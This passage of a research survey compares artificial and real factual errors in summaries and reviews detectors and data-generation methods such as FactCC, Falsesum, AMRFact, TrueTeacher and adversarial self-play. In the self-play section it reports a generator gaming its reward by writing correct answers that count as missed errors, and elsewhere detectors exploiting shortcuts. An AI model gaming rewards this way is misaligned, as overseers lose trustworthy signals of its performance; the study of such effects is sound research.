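Two earlier tests of SummaC together give a rough comparison of artificial and real errors in summaries. In *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*, Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023) ran several detectors on 25 hand-picked examples of each type of FactCC edit. SummaC caught all 100 of the date swaps, entity swaps, number swaps and negations, and 20 of the 25 pronoun swaps. The last column of the table gives the share of real FRANK errors that SummaC-Conv missed in Luo and colleagues' experiments.

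| FRANK category | Closest FactCC edit | Artificial errors missed | Real errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Entity swap | 0% | 23.4% |
| Circumstance | Date swap | 0% | 15.5% |
| Predicate | Negation | 0% | 18.1% |
| Coreference | Pronoun swap | 20% | 67.9% |

The exact differences are unreliable because the two tests used different thresholds and possibly different versions of SummaC, and each row has only 25 examples. But a detector that missed 15% of errors of the kinds in the first three rows would have almost no chance of catching all 75 examples, so the difference within these categories is probably real. Changing the proportions of FactCC's edits wouldn't remove it.

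The coreference row is harder to interpret because the category contains such different errors. SummaC's last layer was also trained on FactCC's artificial examples, which gave it an advantage on the edits. One reason real errors can be harder for a detector than artificial ones is that it was trained on the output of one editing program.

### Traces of the edit

An edit can leave a sentence that looks wrong even to someone who hasn't read the article. If the sentence says that engineer Ruth Adler praised "his team", the pronoun is suspicious. FactCC's "Charlton coach Bordeaux" is more obviously wrong. A detector can learn to look for such traces instead of comparing the summary with the article, but this shortcut fails on fluent summaries without them.

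Utama and colleagues measured how much the traces reveal by training classifiers without the article. The figures are the classifiers' accuracy in telling supported from unsupported examples.

| Classifier | FactCC | DocNLI | Falsesum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the more common label | 50.8 | 53.6 | 50.0 |
| Averaged word vectors | 60.4 | 70.4 | 56.1 |
| RoBERTa | 82.2 | 78.5 | 69.4 |

The DocNLI collection includes news summaries in which a language model replaced words or sentences. RoBERTa, a pretrained language model about the same size as BERT, labelled 82% of the FactCC examples correctly without seeing the article, which it would need to check the facts.

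The classifier that averages word vectors, which ignores word order, did much worse on FactCC than RoBERTa. This suggests that FactCC's traces lie mostly in how words fit together, such as a woman's name paired with "his". The gap between the two classifiers is smaller on DocNLI, so more of its traces seem to be in individual words. Using a language model to make DocNLI's changes did not remove the traces.

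These scores show that a shortcut is available, but a detector that is also given the article may not use it. Including both a supported and an unsupported version of each summary in the training data can make shortcuts less useful, because the summary's topic and general style then don't predict the label. A minimal pair is the strictest form of this, since its two summaries differ only in the words that carry the error. Pairing helped only a little in Utama and colleagues' data, where keeping only one version of each summary lowered the average score on real summaries by 1.1 points.

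A detector that reads the article can still use a shortcut. FactCC's supported examples are article sentences and close paraphrases, so high overlap with the article suggests that an example is supported. Utama and colleagues divided FactCC's real, human-labelled summaries into five groups by how much text they copied. On a group with high overlap, the detector trained on FactCC data scored close to 50%, mostly because it labelled false summaries as supported. A detector using this shortcut misses errors like the one in the goldfish summary, which copies the article's wording.

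Belikova and Rykov similarly warn that the distribution of errors in an artificial test set may reflect how someone built the set. The shortcut also raises scores on a test set made with the same program as the training set, which helps explain why detectors can do so well on held-out artificial examples.

### One edit in a clean sentence

A detector can find most rule-based corruptions by comparing the corrupted sentence with its closest match in the article. But when a summarizer combines information wrongly, the error may not be in any single word.

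In the invented bridge article, Adler said on 3 May that her team had found 14 cracks, and Osei said repairs would take six weeks. Suppose a summarizer writes, "The 14 cracks found on 3 May will take six weeks to repair." The numbers and the date all come from the article, but 3 May is the day Adler spoke, and her team may have found the cracks earlier. To notice this, the detector has to work out which event the date belongs to.

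The false claim may also be a minor part of the sentence. Goyal and Durrett contrast summaries with the data used in automatic fact-checking, where the claim is usually a plain statement written by a person. A summary can make a claim in a description such as "two-time winner" while the main clause is about something else, so checking only the main clause would miss it.

Language models also detect errors more easily when another model has made several trivial edits, according to *SummExecEdit* (2024), a benchmark of edited summaries. Multiple edits would make detection easier even if no single edit were easy to spot. If a detector catches each edit half the time, independently of the others, it will catch at least one of three edits in 87.5% of summaries. By comparison, most of the faulty news summaries in RAGTruth had only one marked error.

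A language model's errors may also be statements that another language model would predict. *DetailVerifyBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a caption that mentions a Safari icon in the row of applications on a Mac screen. The icon is usually there but was missing from this image, and most of the models that checked the caption did not detect the error. A random swap is less likely to produce such a plausible error. In a summary, the equivalent would be background information that is usually true of a person or place but isn't in the article.

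These explanations fit the examples, but the experiments don't isolate them. That would require errors of the same category and plausibility, some worked into sentences that combine several facts and others inserted as single-word changes. Comparing a detector's scores on the two groups would then show how much combining facts matters.

### Edits that don't create an error

Artificial data also contains wrong labels. Utama and colleagues read 200 of their negatives and found that only 86% of those meant to be intrinsic and 81% of those meant to be extrinsic were inconsistent with the article. Sometimes the model had chosen a phrase with nearly the same meaning as the original, or had correctly guessed the words it was supposed to replace. It also often made the wrong kind of error, and only 65% of the extrinsic examples had the intended type.

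*LLMs as Factual Reasoners* gives examples of edits that leave a summary correct, such as changing "a novel method" to "a new method" or "delete TikTok" to "remove TikTok". If a program labeled every edited summary as unsupported, a detector trained on those labels would learn to reject good paraphrases. Laban and colleagues chose their examples by hand even for the much simpler FactCC rules, because they didn't want to rely on the automatic labels.

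In a test set, these labeling mistakes make artificial errors look harder to detect than they are. If the two kinds of Falsesum negatives are equally common, a perfect detector would reject about 83.5% of them and correctly approve the rest, but the score would count those approvals as misses. The effect on training may be smaller. Utama and colleagues argue that a pretrained model can learn a good classifier despite this much noise.

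### References that contain errors

Examples wrongly labeled as supported can be more damaging. Many artificial datasets start with human-written reference summaries and assume they are correct. Goyal and Durrett cite a finding by Maynez and colleagues that about 75% of XSum's references contain something the article doesn't support.

Suppose the reference summary for the bridge article is "Harwick council will close the 90-year-old Mill Lane bridge on 20 June", but the article doesn't give the bridge's age. The program labels this sentence as supported, then swaps the date and labels the result as unsupported. A detector trained on the pair learns to flag a wrong date but accept an invented age.

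In the paraphrase data that Goyal and Durrett tested, only information that was new in a paraphrase counted as unsupported, so anything that an XSum reference had already added counted as supported. Detectors trained on this data therefore learned to accept extrinsic additions, the most common kind of error in BART's XSum summaries. This is a good explanation for why the detectors did little better than guessing on real XSum summaries.

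Unreliable reference summaries can't be the only reason artificial errors transfer badly, because detectors trained on paraphrases of CNN/DailyMail's more reliable references also did much worse on real summaries than on artificial ones.

For their tests, Gabriel and colleagues assumed only that a reference is at least as accurate as the same reference with errors added. This holds in the bridge example, where the version with both the wrong date and the invented age is worse than the one with only the invented age. Researchers can therefore use the data to test whether a metric's score falls when errors are added, even if some references were already wrong, but they can't rely on it for examples of correct summaries.

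Sets of real summaries have wrong labels too. GPT-4 rejected 101 summaries that AggreFact listed as consistent. Laban and colleagues had someone read its explanations, and 80 of the explanations correctly identified a factual error, at least in part. They estimate that at least 6% of the labels in that part of AggreFact are wrong. A detector loses points for each such error it finds, so some of the gap between artificial and real scores comes from errors that the human annotators missed.

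### Are artificial errors easier to find?

The largest recent difference between artificial and real errors comes from image captions rather than summaries, so it is only indirect evidence. For *DetailVerifyBench*, Gemini-3-Pro described 1,000 images, including screenshots, charts and film posters, in captions that averaged over 200 words. Annotators corrected the factual mistakes while changing as little else as possible, and the words they changed marked the real errors.

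Wang and colleagues then had Gemini-3-Flash insert new errors into the corrected captions. GPT-5.2 tried to find these errors without the image, and the program removed any that GPT-5.2 found because they were too obvious. Gemini-3-Flash used this feedback to insert harder ones, and the cycle ran twice. A range of models then received each image with its caption and had to mark the wrong words. The table gives F1 scores for five of these models. F1 combines recall (the share of wrong words that a model marked) with precision (the share of marked words that were wrong).

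| Model | Real errors | Injected errors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 0.12 | 0.66 |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Preview | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

The injected errors were far easier for most of the models to spot than the real ones, even though filtering had already removed many easy injected errors. GPT-5.2 scored 0.63 on the injected errors before filtering and 0.43 after two rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 is the exception in the table, as it marked few errors of either kind.

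Precision depends partly on how many wrong words there are to find, so recall is the fairer comparison. Gemini-3-Pro-Preview marked 66% of the injected wrong words and 10% of the real ones. Differences in the mix of error categories explain little of this gap, because the model's recall was 43 to 62 points higher on injected errors in each of the eight categories with scores for both kinds. Two more categories, scenes and camera angles, had only nine real errors between them.

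The within-category term is an average of these eight differences, weighted by the real mix, so it should also lie between 43 and 62 points. The total gap in recall is 56 points, so differences within the categories would account for most of it. This is only an estimate, because Wang and colleagues seem to have averaged the overall and per-category scores differently.

Wang and colleagues say the gap is expected because injected errors are local changes to clean text, while real errors are tied to how the model generates the caption. Selection may also explain part of the gap. Gemini-3-Pro made all the real errors while looking at the image, so they are mistakes a strong model couldn't avoid, whereas Gemini-3-Flash injected the artificial ones from the text alone. Gemini-3-Pro may also be especially bad at finding its own mistakes, but GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 had similar trouble with them.

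The injected errors were still useful for comparing models. Model rankings by F1 on real and injected errors had a correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean the same order. Part of this agreement comes from weak models that did badly on both, and Qwen3.5-397B ranked first on real errors but third on injected ones.

Gabriel and colleagues found less agreement between artificial and real errors in summaries. They correlated several metrics with the number of errors inserted into reference summaries, and with human error labels for T5's summaries of 250 XSum articles and 250 chat conversations. A good metric's score falls as errors increase, so its correlation should be negative.

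| Metric | XSum, inserted entity errors | XSum, other inserted errors | XSum, real errors | Chats, real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEQA | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| BERTScore | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.17 | 0.03 |
| ROUGE-2 | −0.97 | −1.00 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| ROUGE-L | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

ROUGE-L scores a summary by its overlap with another text, measured in matching word sequences. The score rose when Gabriel and colleagues inserted errors that didn't involve entities, and its correlation with factuality also had the wrong sign on the real XSum summaries. The artificial errors had therefore correctly shown that ROUGE-L is a bad measure of factuality. But FEQA passed the artificial test perfectly and had almost no relation to the real errors, so passing such a test is weak evidence that a metric works.

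The sizes of the correlations for inserted and real errors aren't comparable. Those for inserted errors come from only three points, the average scores with one, two and three errors. Averaging over hundreds of summaries removes nearly all the random variation, so even a tiny but steady decline gives a correlation of −1.00. The correlations for real errors come from individual summaries, so they still include that variation. Real errors may be harder for these metrics to detect, but the difference is much smaller than the table suggests.

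Language models and specialised detectors from 2023 and earlier also mostly did better on artificial errors. Laban and colleagues tested them on the hand-picked FactCC edits, on AggreFact's summaries by the newest systems, and on DialSummEval, a set of dialogue summaries rated by people. The table gives balanced accuracy.

| Detector | FactCC edits | AggreFact | DialSummEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC | 96.8 | 71.6 | 62.7 |
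| QAFactEval | 93.6 | 73.9 | 64.4 |
| GPT-4 | 91.3 | 73.6 | 68.4 |
| DAE | 67.2 | 76.0 | 56.2 |

Of the four detectors, DAE did worst on the artificial edits and best on AggreFact. It caught only 12% of the date swaps and 44% of the entity swaps, which the other detectors caught easily. If this was the published version, it was trained on human labels of XSum summaries, where the errors are mostly of other kinds. How hard an error is to spot therefore depends on the detector, and artificial errors can be harder than real ones for a detector trained on real errors.

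Laban and colleagues also built SummEdits, a benchmark of artificial errors that was difficult for nearly every model they tested. An annotator first checked that a summary was fluent and consistent with its document. A language model or a person then made many small edits to the summary, and the same annotator labelled each edited version. One edit changed "limited" training data to "abundant". Another changed an order to delete TikTok from work devices into a statement that employees were not required to delete it.

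An edited summary could still be correct, so signs of editing didn't reveal the label. Annotators agreed closely (an estimated 0.9 or so), and the method cost about a twentieth as much per example as earlier benchmarks. Most of the language models scored close to chance across the benchmark's ten kinds of text, which included legal, financial and scientific documents, and only four beat QAFactEval.

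GPT-4 did best but remained 8% below the estimated human score. *SummExecEdit* gives its accuracy on the verified edits as 82.4%, lower than on FactCC's edits but higher than on AggreFact. This suggests that the verified edits were easier for GPT-4 than real errors, although wrong labels in AggreFact account for some of that gap.

Later edited summaries were harder still. In *SummExecEdit*, all of the more than 20 language models tested accepted the same 60 inconsistent summaries as consistent. Artificial errors are not always easier to spot, because their difficulty depends on how they are created and selected. Selection also affects the difficulty of tests with real errors, such as FaithBench, which deliberately uses disputed summaries. The evidence does indicate that simple edits to clean text are usually easier to find than errors a model makes by itself, at least for detectors that haven't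 learned mainly from real errors.

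## Can a language model write more realistic errors?

Rule-based corruptions are often easy to find because the program changes a word and leaves the rest of the sentence alone. A language model can write the whole sentence, so the grammar fits and the false claim can sound plausible. But without a fixed edit, a developer needs some other reason to believe the sentence is wrong. Researchers have tried several ways of getting a model to make errors, and some produce more trustworthy labels than others.

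### Low-ranked paraphrases

The paraphrase data in the transfer experiments began as training material for DAE, the detector that judges each grammatical link between words separately. In *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*, Goyal and Durrett (2020) wanted training data with the mistakes that text generators make by themselves, such as giving a verb the wrong subject. They took 20,000 sentences with known paraphrases and had a paraphrasing model write ten new versions of each, ranked by probability. They assumed that the top version would usually be right and the lowest-ranked ones would often contain errors.

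A program then labelled the links in the lowest-ranked versions:

- A link that also occurs in the original sentence or its known paraphrase counts as supported.
- A link that occurs in neither of these but does occur in the top-ranked version gets no label, because it may be correct.
- Any other link counts as unsupported.

For the sentence about Ruth Adler's team finding 14 cracks, a low-ranked version might read "The bridge found 14 cracks." The link between "14" and "cracks" is supported, but the link that makes the bridge the subject of "found" isn't. If the version instead reads "Her team spotted 14 cracks", the program will wrongly label the links to "spotted" as unsupported, unless the known paraphrase or the top version uses that word.

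Goyal and Durrett labelled 100 sentence pairs by hand and agreed with 82% of the automatic labels. Correct synonyms caused some of the disagreements. Others came from links that the program had labelled as supported, which matched the original exactly but were in the wrong context. The goldfish summary also reuses the article's own words in the wrong context, so the method would probably mislabel similar errors.

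They also trained DAE on sentences in which a program had swapped words of the same grammatical type. It judged 98.5% of the links correctly on held-out sentences of this kind but only 71.6% on the paraphrases, where calling every link supported would have scored 72.7%. DAE trained on paraphrases transferred much better, judging 90.2% of the links correctly on the sentences with swapped words. However, a program had labelled both test sets, and on real CNN/DailyMail summaries, detectors trained on the paraphrases did worse than those trained on errors made with the FactCC rules. This is probably because the paraphrasing model rewrites a short text that is already correct, while a summarizer has to select and combine information from a long article.

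### Hiding the correct information

Three methods from 2022 and 2023 train a model to write correct summaries and then hide information that it needs.

*Masked Summarization to Generate Factually Inconsistent Summaries for Improved Factual Consistency Checking* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2022) introduced MFMA, the method behind one of the detectors that missed the goldfish error. A program hides some of the names and noun phrases in an article and its reference summary, and BART learns to restore the summary from what remains. The team trained BART on half of the CNN/DailyMail training data, then used it to fill in the summaries of the other half. They labelled the filled-in summaries as unsupported, assuming that BART would guess wrongly somewhere.

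How realistic a language model's errors are depends on how much of the text is hidden from it. In one reference summary, Tropical Storm Andrea is moving north at 6 mph and forecasters expect little change in its strength. With 40% of the names and noun phrases in the article hidden, BART reproduced the summary almost word for word, so the supposed negative example was correct apart from a misspelled "Andrea". With 80% hidden, it wrote that the storm was moving at 12 mph and that "a significant increase in strength" was forecast. Without any article, a similar model turned the football coach Guus Hiddink into the president of Russia, an error too obvious to be useful. Lee and colleagues got the best results on human-labelled validation summaries by hiding 60% in the article and 80% in the summary.

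Falsesum, by Utama and colleagues, extracts verbs and the phrases that go with them from the article and from one sentence of the reference summary, shuffles them into lists, and cuts some of them out of the sentence. The language model T5 learns to fill the gaps using lists that still contain the correct phrases. To produce an intrinsic error, Falsesum removes the correct phrases from the lists, so T5 has to use others from the article. For example, "Two Pennsylvania judges plead guilty to federal fraud charges" became "Many of the children face federal fraud charges." For extrinsic errors, the correct phrases are missing from the lists during training too, so T5 learns to invent something that fits.

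In *NonFactS*, Soleimani, Monz and Worring (2023) wanted a method that didn't depend on extracting phrases correctly. They cut a reference sentence in half and trained BART to complete it from the article and a list of words that included some of the missing ones. To make a negative example, they filled the list only with random words from the article and masked every article word that also occurred in the reference. This turned "Shanghai has long been a unique city in China" into "Shanghai has long been a hub for housing."

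Each of these models learned to write the correct summary and makes mistakes because it lacks information, so its errors resemble sampled errors more than deliberate falsehoods do. But a real summarizer usually has the whole article. The summarizer that gave the goldfish the koi carp's weight had both weights available and used the wrong one. Hiding information better imitates a summarizer that fills a gap with a plausible guess.

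The labels are also uncertain, because the method doesn't check that the guess was wrong. Soleimani and colleagues read 100 of their negatives and found that 85 were unsupported, about the same proportion as in Falsesum. One of their published examples seems to be mislabelled. In the article, aid organisations expect about 4,000 people in Tai, a town in Ivory Coast, and in the supposedly false summary, humanitarian groups expect 4,000 refugees in Côte d'Ivoire.

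### Editing a meaning graph

*AMRFact* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) returns to fixed edits but applies them to a sentence's meaning instead of its words. It uses Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), which represents a sentence as a graph. The nodes are concepts, such as a person or an action, and labelled connections show how they relate. In the graph for "Adler criticised Osei", one connection marks Adler as the person criticising and another marks Osei as the person criticised.

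A parser converts each reference sentence into such a graph, a program changes the graph, and a language model turns it back into a sentence. The edits imitate five of the FRANK categories:

- **Predicate:** add or remove a negation, or replace a concept with its opposite.
- **Entity:** exchange the person who acts and the person acted on, or replace a name or number.
- **Circumstance:** replace a time or place, or strengthen the modality, for instance from permitting something to requiring it.
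- **Discourse link:** change "before" to "after", or reverse cause and effect.
- **Out-of-article:** insert a name, time or place that isn't in the article.

If a summary of the bridge article said that the council was closing the bridge because engineers had found cracks, the program could change this so that the closure caused the cracks. No FactCC rule can do this. In one published example, the program removes the concept "consider" from a sentence about Donald Trump and the special counsel Robert Mueller, so in the new sentence Trump says he will fire Mueller.

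The program knows which category it has imitated, but an edit can still fail to create an error. Qiu and colleagues therefore filter the results. Let S⁺ be the original sentence, S⁻ the edited one and D the article. An edited sentence stays in the data only if

entailment(S⁺, S⁻) < τ₁ and BARTScore(D, S⁻) > τ₂

The first condition uses an NLI model to remove edits that still follow from the original sentence. The second removes sentences that differ too much from the article. The thresholds τ₁ and τ₂ were chosen by experiment. The edits produced 141,570 negatives. The final dataset has only 15,834 examples, half of them negative, so it includes fewer than 6% of the edited sentences.

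The first condition has a weakness, because it compares the edited sentence with the reference summary rather than the article. One article says the tennis player Martina Hingis was suspended for two years in 2007 for testing positive for cocaine at Wimbledon. The reference summary says she has ended her two-year ban. AMRFact's example of a predicate error changes "ended" to "began", so that Hingis "began a two-year ban after testing positive for cocaine at 2007 Wimbledon". The edited sentence contradicts the reference but agrees with the article. To catch such cases, the filter would have to check the sentence against the article, which is the task the detector is supposed to learn.

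### Which errors the methods can reach

The next table covers errors that the FactCC rules can't produce. The entries follow from the procedures and their published examples. "By chance" means that the model may produce the error, but the method isn't designed to produce it.

| Method | Verb replaced | Roles exchanged | Wrong order or cause | Pronoun without its referent | Information from outside the article |
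|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-ranked paraphrases | By chance | By chance | By chance | By chance | By chance |
| MFMA | Rarely | By chance | By chance | By chance | By chance |
| Falsesum | By design | By chance | By chance | By chance | By design |
| NonFactS | By chance | By chance | By chance | By chance | By chance |
| AMRFact | By design | By design | By design | No | By design |

MFMA rarely replaces a verb because it hides only names and noun phrases. But when Lee and colleagues hid single words instead, their detector's average score on CNN/DailyMail summaries fell from 73.9% to 58.6%.

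AMRFact was designed to cover the widest range of errors but has few examples of some. Predicate and entity errors make up about 70% of its negatives, and discourse link errors only 3.7%, or roughly 290 sentences. The discourse link errors all occur within single sentences, so a detector trained on AMRFact still gets no examples of false connections between sentences. Qiu and colleagues left out coreference errors because a single sentence rarely contains them.

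MFMA fills in summaries that are several sentences long, so it could accidentally remove a referent. If it does, this probably happens too rarely to help much in training a detector, since MFMA's detector missed about two thirds of the real coreference and discourse link errors in FRANK.

### Gains on human-labelled summaries

MFMA, Falsesum and NonFactS have each been compared directly with FactCC data on several sets of real summaries. The detectors within each row of the table have the same design, and most scores are balanced accuracy.

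| Model-written data | Test summaries | FactCC data | Model-written data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFMA | Four sets from CNN/DailyMail | 68.2 | 73.9 | +5.7 |
| MFMA | Three sets from XSum | 61.2 | 60.9 | −0.3 |
| Falsesum | Four sets, mostly CNN/DailyMail | 69.0 | 74.2 | +5.2 |
| NonFactS | The same four sets as Falsesum | 69.0 | 77.2 | +8.2 |

Only Falsesum and NonFactS can be compared directly, because they use the same benchmark, base model and training set size. Qiu and colleagues tested AMRFact on the AggreFact summaries written by BART and other recent pretrained systems, and report that it did significantly better than earlier detectors.

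MFMA's gain over FactCC data varied between test sets. On the real summaries that Kryściński and colleagues labelled, MFMA scored 84.5%, compared with 71.3% for FactCC data. On the other three CNN/DailyMail sets, the gain averaged about 3 points. Lee and colleagues had used the validation half of Kryściński and colleagues' summaries to choose how much text to hide, which may have favoured MFMA on the test half.

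Falsesum's gains range from almost 10 points on that collection to 1.6 points on QAGS, a set that includes XSum summaries. NonFactS did slightly worse than FactCC data on QAGS, at 72.5% against 73.5%. Soleimani and colleagues suspect that this is because QAGS counts ungrammatical sentences as errors, while their negatives are nearly all grammatical. This mismatch should matter less for summaries written by large language models, which are seldom ungrammatical.

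More realistic negatives did little to improve error detection on XSum summaries. Lee and colleagues attribute this to having made their negatives only from CNN/DailyMail. But when Soleimani and colleagues built a version of NonFactS from XSum, it didn't significantly improve their results on the XSum summaries of Maynez and colleagues, where their detectors scored 53% to 54%. Here too, they suspect that ungrammatical summaries are a cause. The unsupported additions in XSum's references are another likely cause, because they make some positive examples wrongly labeled as factual, and more realistic negatives can't correct those labels.

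Soleimani and colleagues also tried doing without reference summaries. They used random sentences from the articles as correct summaries, deleted them from the articles so that the detector couldn't look for a copy, and made negatives from them as before. With 100,000 examples from CNN/DailyMail, their RoBERTa detector scored 57.8%, far below the 75.9% it reached with references. With 200,000 examples, the scores were 71.2% and 76.4%, and by 400,000 the version without references had caught up. The method is useful for kinds of document that nobody has summarized, although the rest of an article may not always support the deleted sentence.

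### Asking a model for an error

A developer can prompt a large language model to write an error without training it specially. The prompt in *Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) is typical. The model is given a question and some passages and told to write a "plausible but incorrect answer" that sounds confident and either contradicts the passages or adds something to them. It can use wrong facts, faulty reasoning or unsupported claims, but it must stay on the topic and may not copy whole sentences.

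In principle, one can prompt a language model to write an error from any FRANK category, including a pronoun whose referent is missing, or a claim that takes several sentences to check. According to Yang and colleagues, MiniCheck (2024) uses advanced language models to write its training data, and FactCG (2025) makes the data more complex by building claims from knowledge graphs, which are networks of people, places and things with the relations between them. To check a claim that follows several connections in the network, a reader may have to combine several parts of the text.

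For example, "The bridge that Osei's team inspected will close on 20 June" is false, but no single sentence of the bridge article is enough to show it. The first sentence gives the closing date, the second says that Adler's team found the cracks, and the third describes Osei as the deputy mayor. In FRANK this is an ordinary entity error, like many of FactCC's swaps, but a detector can't catch this one by finding the closest sentence and looking for a changed word.

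Errors written on request still depend on what the model treats as an error. The model has to work out what the passages support and then write something different, so it may favour contradictions that it can recognise easily. A summarizer can misread a sentence without detecting the mistake, and a model asked to make mistakes may seldom produce one of that kind. Nobody has measured how large this effect is for summaries. The caption experiment in the previous section is consistent with it, since most models found the inserted errors much more easily than the real ones.

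Even without a prompt, a model's tendencies affect its errors. Falsesum's T5 often reused phrases from the article when it was supposed to produce new ones, and Utama and colleagues suspect this happened because copying was easier. The balance between error types can therefore differ from what was intended, and nobody will notice unless they read the output.

The writing model may also leave a recognisable style in its text. Soleimani and colleagues repeated the test in which a classifier doesn't see the article. A large version of RoBERTa scored 73.5% on Falsesum and 72.1% on NonFactS. Background knowledge may explain some of this performance, because a reader who knows Shanghai can doubt that it has long been "a hub for housing" without seeing the article. The test can't separate such knowledge from style.

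A detector trained on NonFactS scored 80.7% on Falsesum, and one trained on Falsesum scored 78.4% on NonFactS, so both must have learned something that applies to more than one writing model. But both datasets use CNN/DailyMail references as their correct summaries, so the detectors could also have learned to recognise those. Researchers can avoid asking a model for errors by collecting summaries that summarizers write in normal use and having a large model label them, as *TrueTeacher* (2023) does.

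### Training the writer along with the detector

Yang and colleagues argue that any fixed generator eventually stops being useful, because the detector learns its patterns until the errors are easy to spot and training on more of them doesn't help. Their method, published in July 2026, therefore trains the generator to keep its errors difficult as the detector improves.

The generator and the detector start as copies of the same model, such as Qwen2.5-7B. The detector first learns from RAGTruth's human labels, and the generator starts with only the prompt for a plausible wrong answer. Each round then has two stages:

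1. The detector stays fixed while the generator learns to write answers that are hard to catch.
2. The generator stays fixed and writes a new set of wrong answers. The original model writes correct answers to go with them, and the detector learns to tell the two apart.

Both stages use reinforcement learning and compare each response's reward with the average for the same input. The detector's reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

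The generator's reward depends on how often the detector catches its answer in ten attempts, which vary because the detector's output is partly random. If r is the share of attempts that succeed,

reward = 1 − r if r > 0, and 0 if r = 0

An answer that the detector catches twice in ten attempts earns 0.8, and one that it always catches earns nothing. An answer that it never catches also earns nothing, because Yang and colleagues want errors that are hard but possible to find. If the detector never notices a certain kind of error, such as a missing referent, the generator therefore gets no reward for writing errors of that kind.

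Without a safeguard, the generator could also earn a reward by writing a correct answer, because the detector would rightly accept it and the program would count this as a missed error. To earn a reward, an answer must therefore omit the known correct answer, contain a name that appears in neither the question nor the passages, or both. A separate penalty of −1 discourages refusals and evasive answers.

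These checks matter a great deal. Without them, none of the ten answers that Yang and colleagues read by hand contained an error, even though the average reward rose to 1.000. (The published formula allows at most 0.9 with ten attempts, so this test may have used a slightly different reward.) With the checks and the penalty, nine of ten answers were wrong. The difference is clear, but ten answers are too few to establish how many labels in the training data are wrong.

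The checks also limit the kinds of error the generator can learn. Suppose the question is how long the bridge repairs will take, and the generator answers, "The 14 cracks found on 3 May will take six weeks to repair." The date is wrong, as in the previous section, but the answer contains the correct "six weeks" and no new names, so it would fail both checks. A program can verify missing answers and new names more easily than a wrong connection between correct facts, so the loop favours those errors.

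### The test against a fixed generator

Yang and colleagues tested whether training the generator helps by running the same two rounds with a generator that never changed. They used a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, and tested it on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of 11 datasets. The measure is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. The last column shows the average score on the four summary datasets, two from AggreFact and two from TofuEval.

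| Stage | Generator | All 11 datasets | Four summary datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-play | None | 82.5 | 75.8 |
| Round 1 | Fixed | 83.3 | 75.2 |
| Round 1 | Trained | 83.8 | 78.6 |
| Round 2 | Fixed | 73.6 | 60.5 |
| Round 2 | Trained | 84.4 | 78.6 |

Over all 11 datasets, the two generators were about equally useful in the first round. On summaries, only the trained generator helped, and its second round added nothing. Yang and colleagues conclude that the gains over several rounds come from changes in the generator, not just from more training.

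The table supports this conclusion but doesn't fully support the paper's explanation. If the fixed generator's errors had merely become too easy, the detector should have stopped improving. Instead, it lost almost 10 points overall and 15 on summaries. It may have come to rely on some feature of the fixed generator's answers that real errors don't share. Unstable training could also cause such a drop, and repeated runs would help distinguish the two causes.

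The tests use real errors. RAGTruth and the four summary datasets contain human-labeled output from summarizers that were meant to be accurate. The training data in the loop is less similar to summaries, because the generator writes wrong answers to questions from the HotpotQA dataset. Any gain on summaries has therefore carried over from question answering.

One round raised the F1 score on RAGTruth's summaries from 69.9 to 72.5 for a Qwen2.5-7B detector and from 66.1 to 68.8 for a Llama-3.1-8B detector. The recall figures are consistent with a test set of 204 faulty summaries, which would mean the Qwen detector caught six more than before. Both detectors had already learned from RAGTruth's own training labels, so this shows that artificial errors can add a little to real ones, but not that they can replace them.

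Yang and colleagues also emphasise that a 7B model that explains its reasoning nearly matched GPT-4o after three rounds, with an average F1 of 74.3 against 74.5 across RAGTruth's three tasks. On summaries alone, GPT-4o scored 74.6 and the 7B model scored 70.5, and the 7B model had done slightly better after the second round than after the third. FaithLens (2026), a detector trained on explanations from a much larger model, averages about 84 on LLM-AggreFact's four summary datasets, more than 5 points above the self-play detector.

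## Is it better to collect the errors that summarizers make?

A developer can let summarizers write normally and then look for mistakes in their summaries, instead of asking a model to make errors. People can find the mistakes, as they did in the summaries used to train FactFT, but they read slowly. A large language model can label summaries much faster, and a developer only has to pay for it once, while preparing the training data.

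### TrueTeacher

Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023), in *TrueTeacher*, were, as far as they knew, the first to use a large language model to produce training data for factuality detectors. Their method has four steps:

1. Train several summarizers. They trained five sizes of Google's T5 model on XSum, the largest with 11 billion parameters.
2. Have every summarizer summarize the same documents. They used CNN/DailyMail articles and ignored the human-written summaries, so the method also works for documents that nobody has summarized.
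3. Ask a large language model to label the summaries. They gave each article and summary to FLAN-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, and asked whether the summary could be inferred from the article, yes or no.
4. Train a smaller detector on the labelled summaries.

They used summarizers of different sizes to get a variety of errors. The small ones made far more of them, according to FLAN-PaLM's labels:

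| Summarizer | Summaries labelled unsupported | Share of its summaries |
|---|---|---|
| T5-small | 190,012 | 68.3% |
| T5-base | 118,480 | 42.4% |
| T5-large | 81,986 | 29.5% |
| T5-3B | 45,662 | 16.6% |
| T5-11B | 39,423 | 14.4% |
| All five | 475,563 | 34.4% |

One article in the data describes a fire truck that sank into a sinkhole in Los Angeles after its crew went to a flooded neighbourhood. Firefighters and city crews worked for hours to pull it out. The collected summary reads, "A firefighter has rescued a truck that sank in Los Angeles, causing extensive flooding." It gets the rescuers wrong and presents the flooding as a result of the accident, although the flooding came first. An editing rule that changes one name or number would not produce this sentence.

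The final detector was a T5-11B model trained on this data and on ANLI, a collection of human-written inference examples. Gekhman and colleagues tested it on five sets of human-labelled real summaries. Its area under the ROC curve was 87.8%, compared with 82.7% for the same model trained on ANLI alone and 84.9% for FLAN-PaLM, which is about 50 times larger. They suggest that the smaller model beat its teacher because it specialised in one task and was trained on the right kind of text.

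### Comparison with edited summaries

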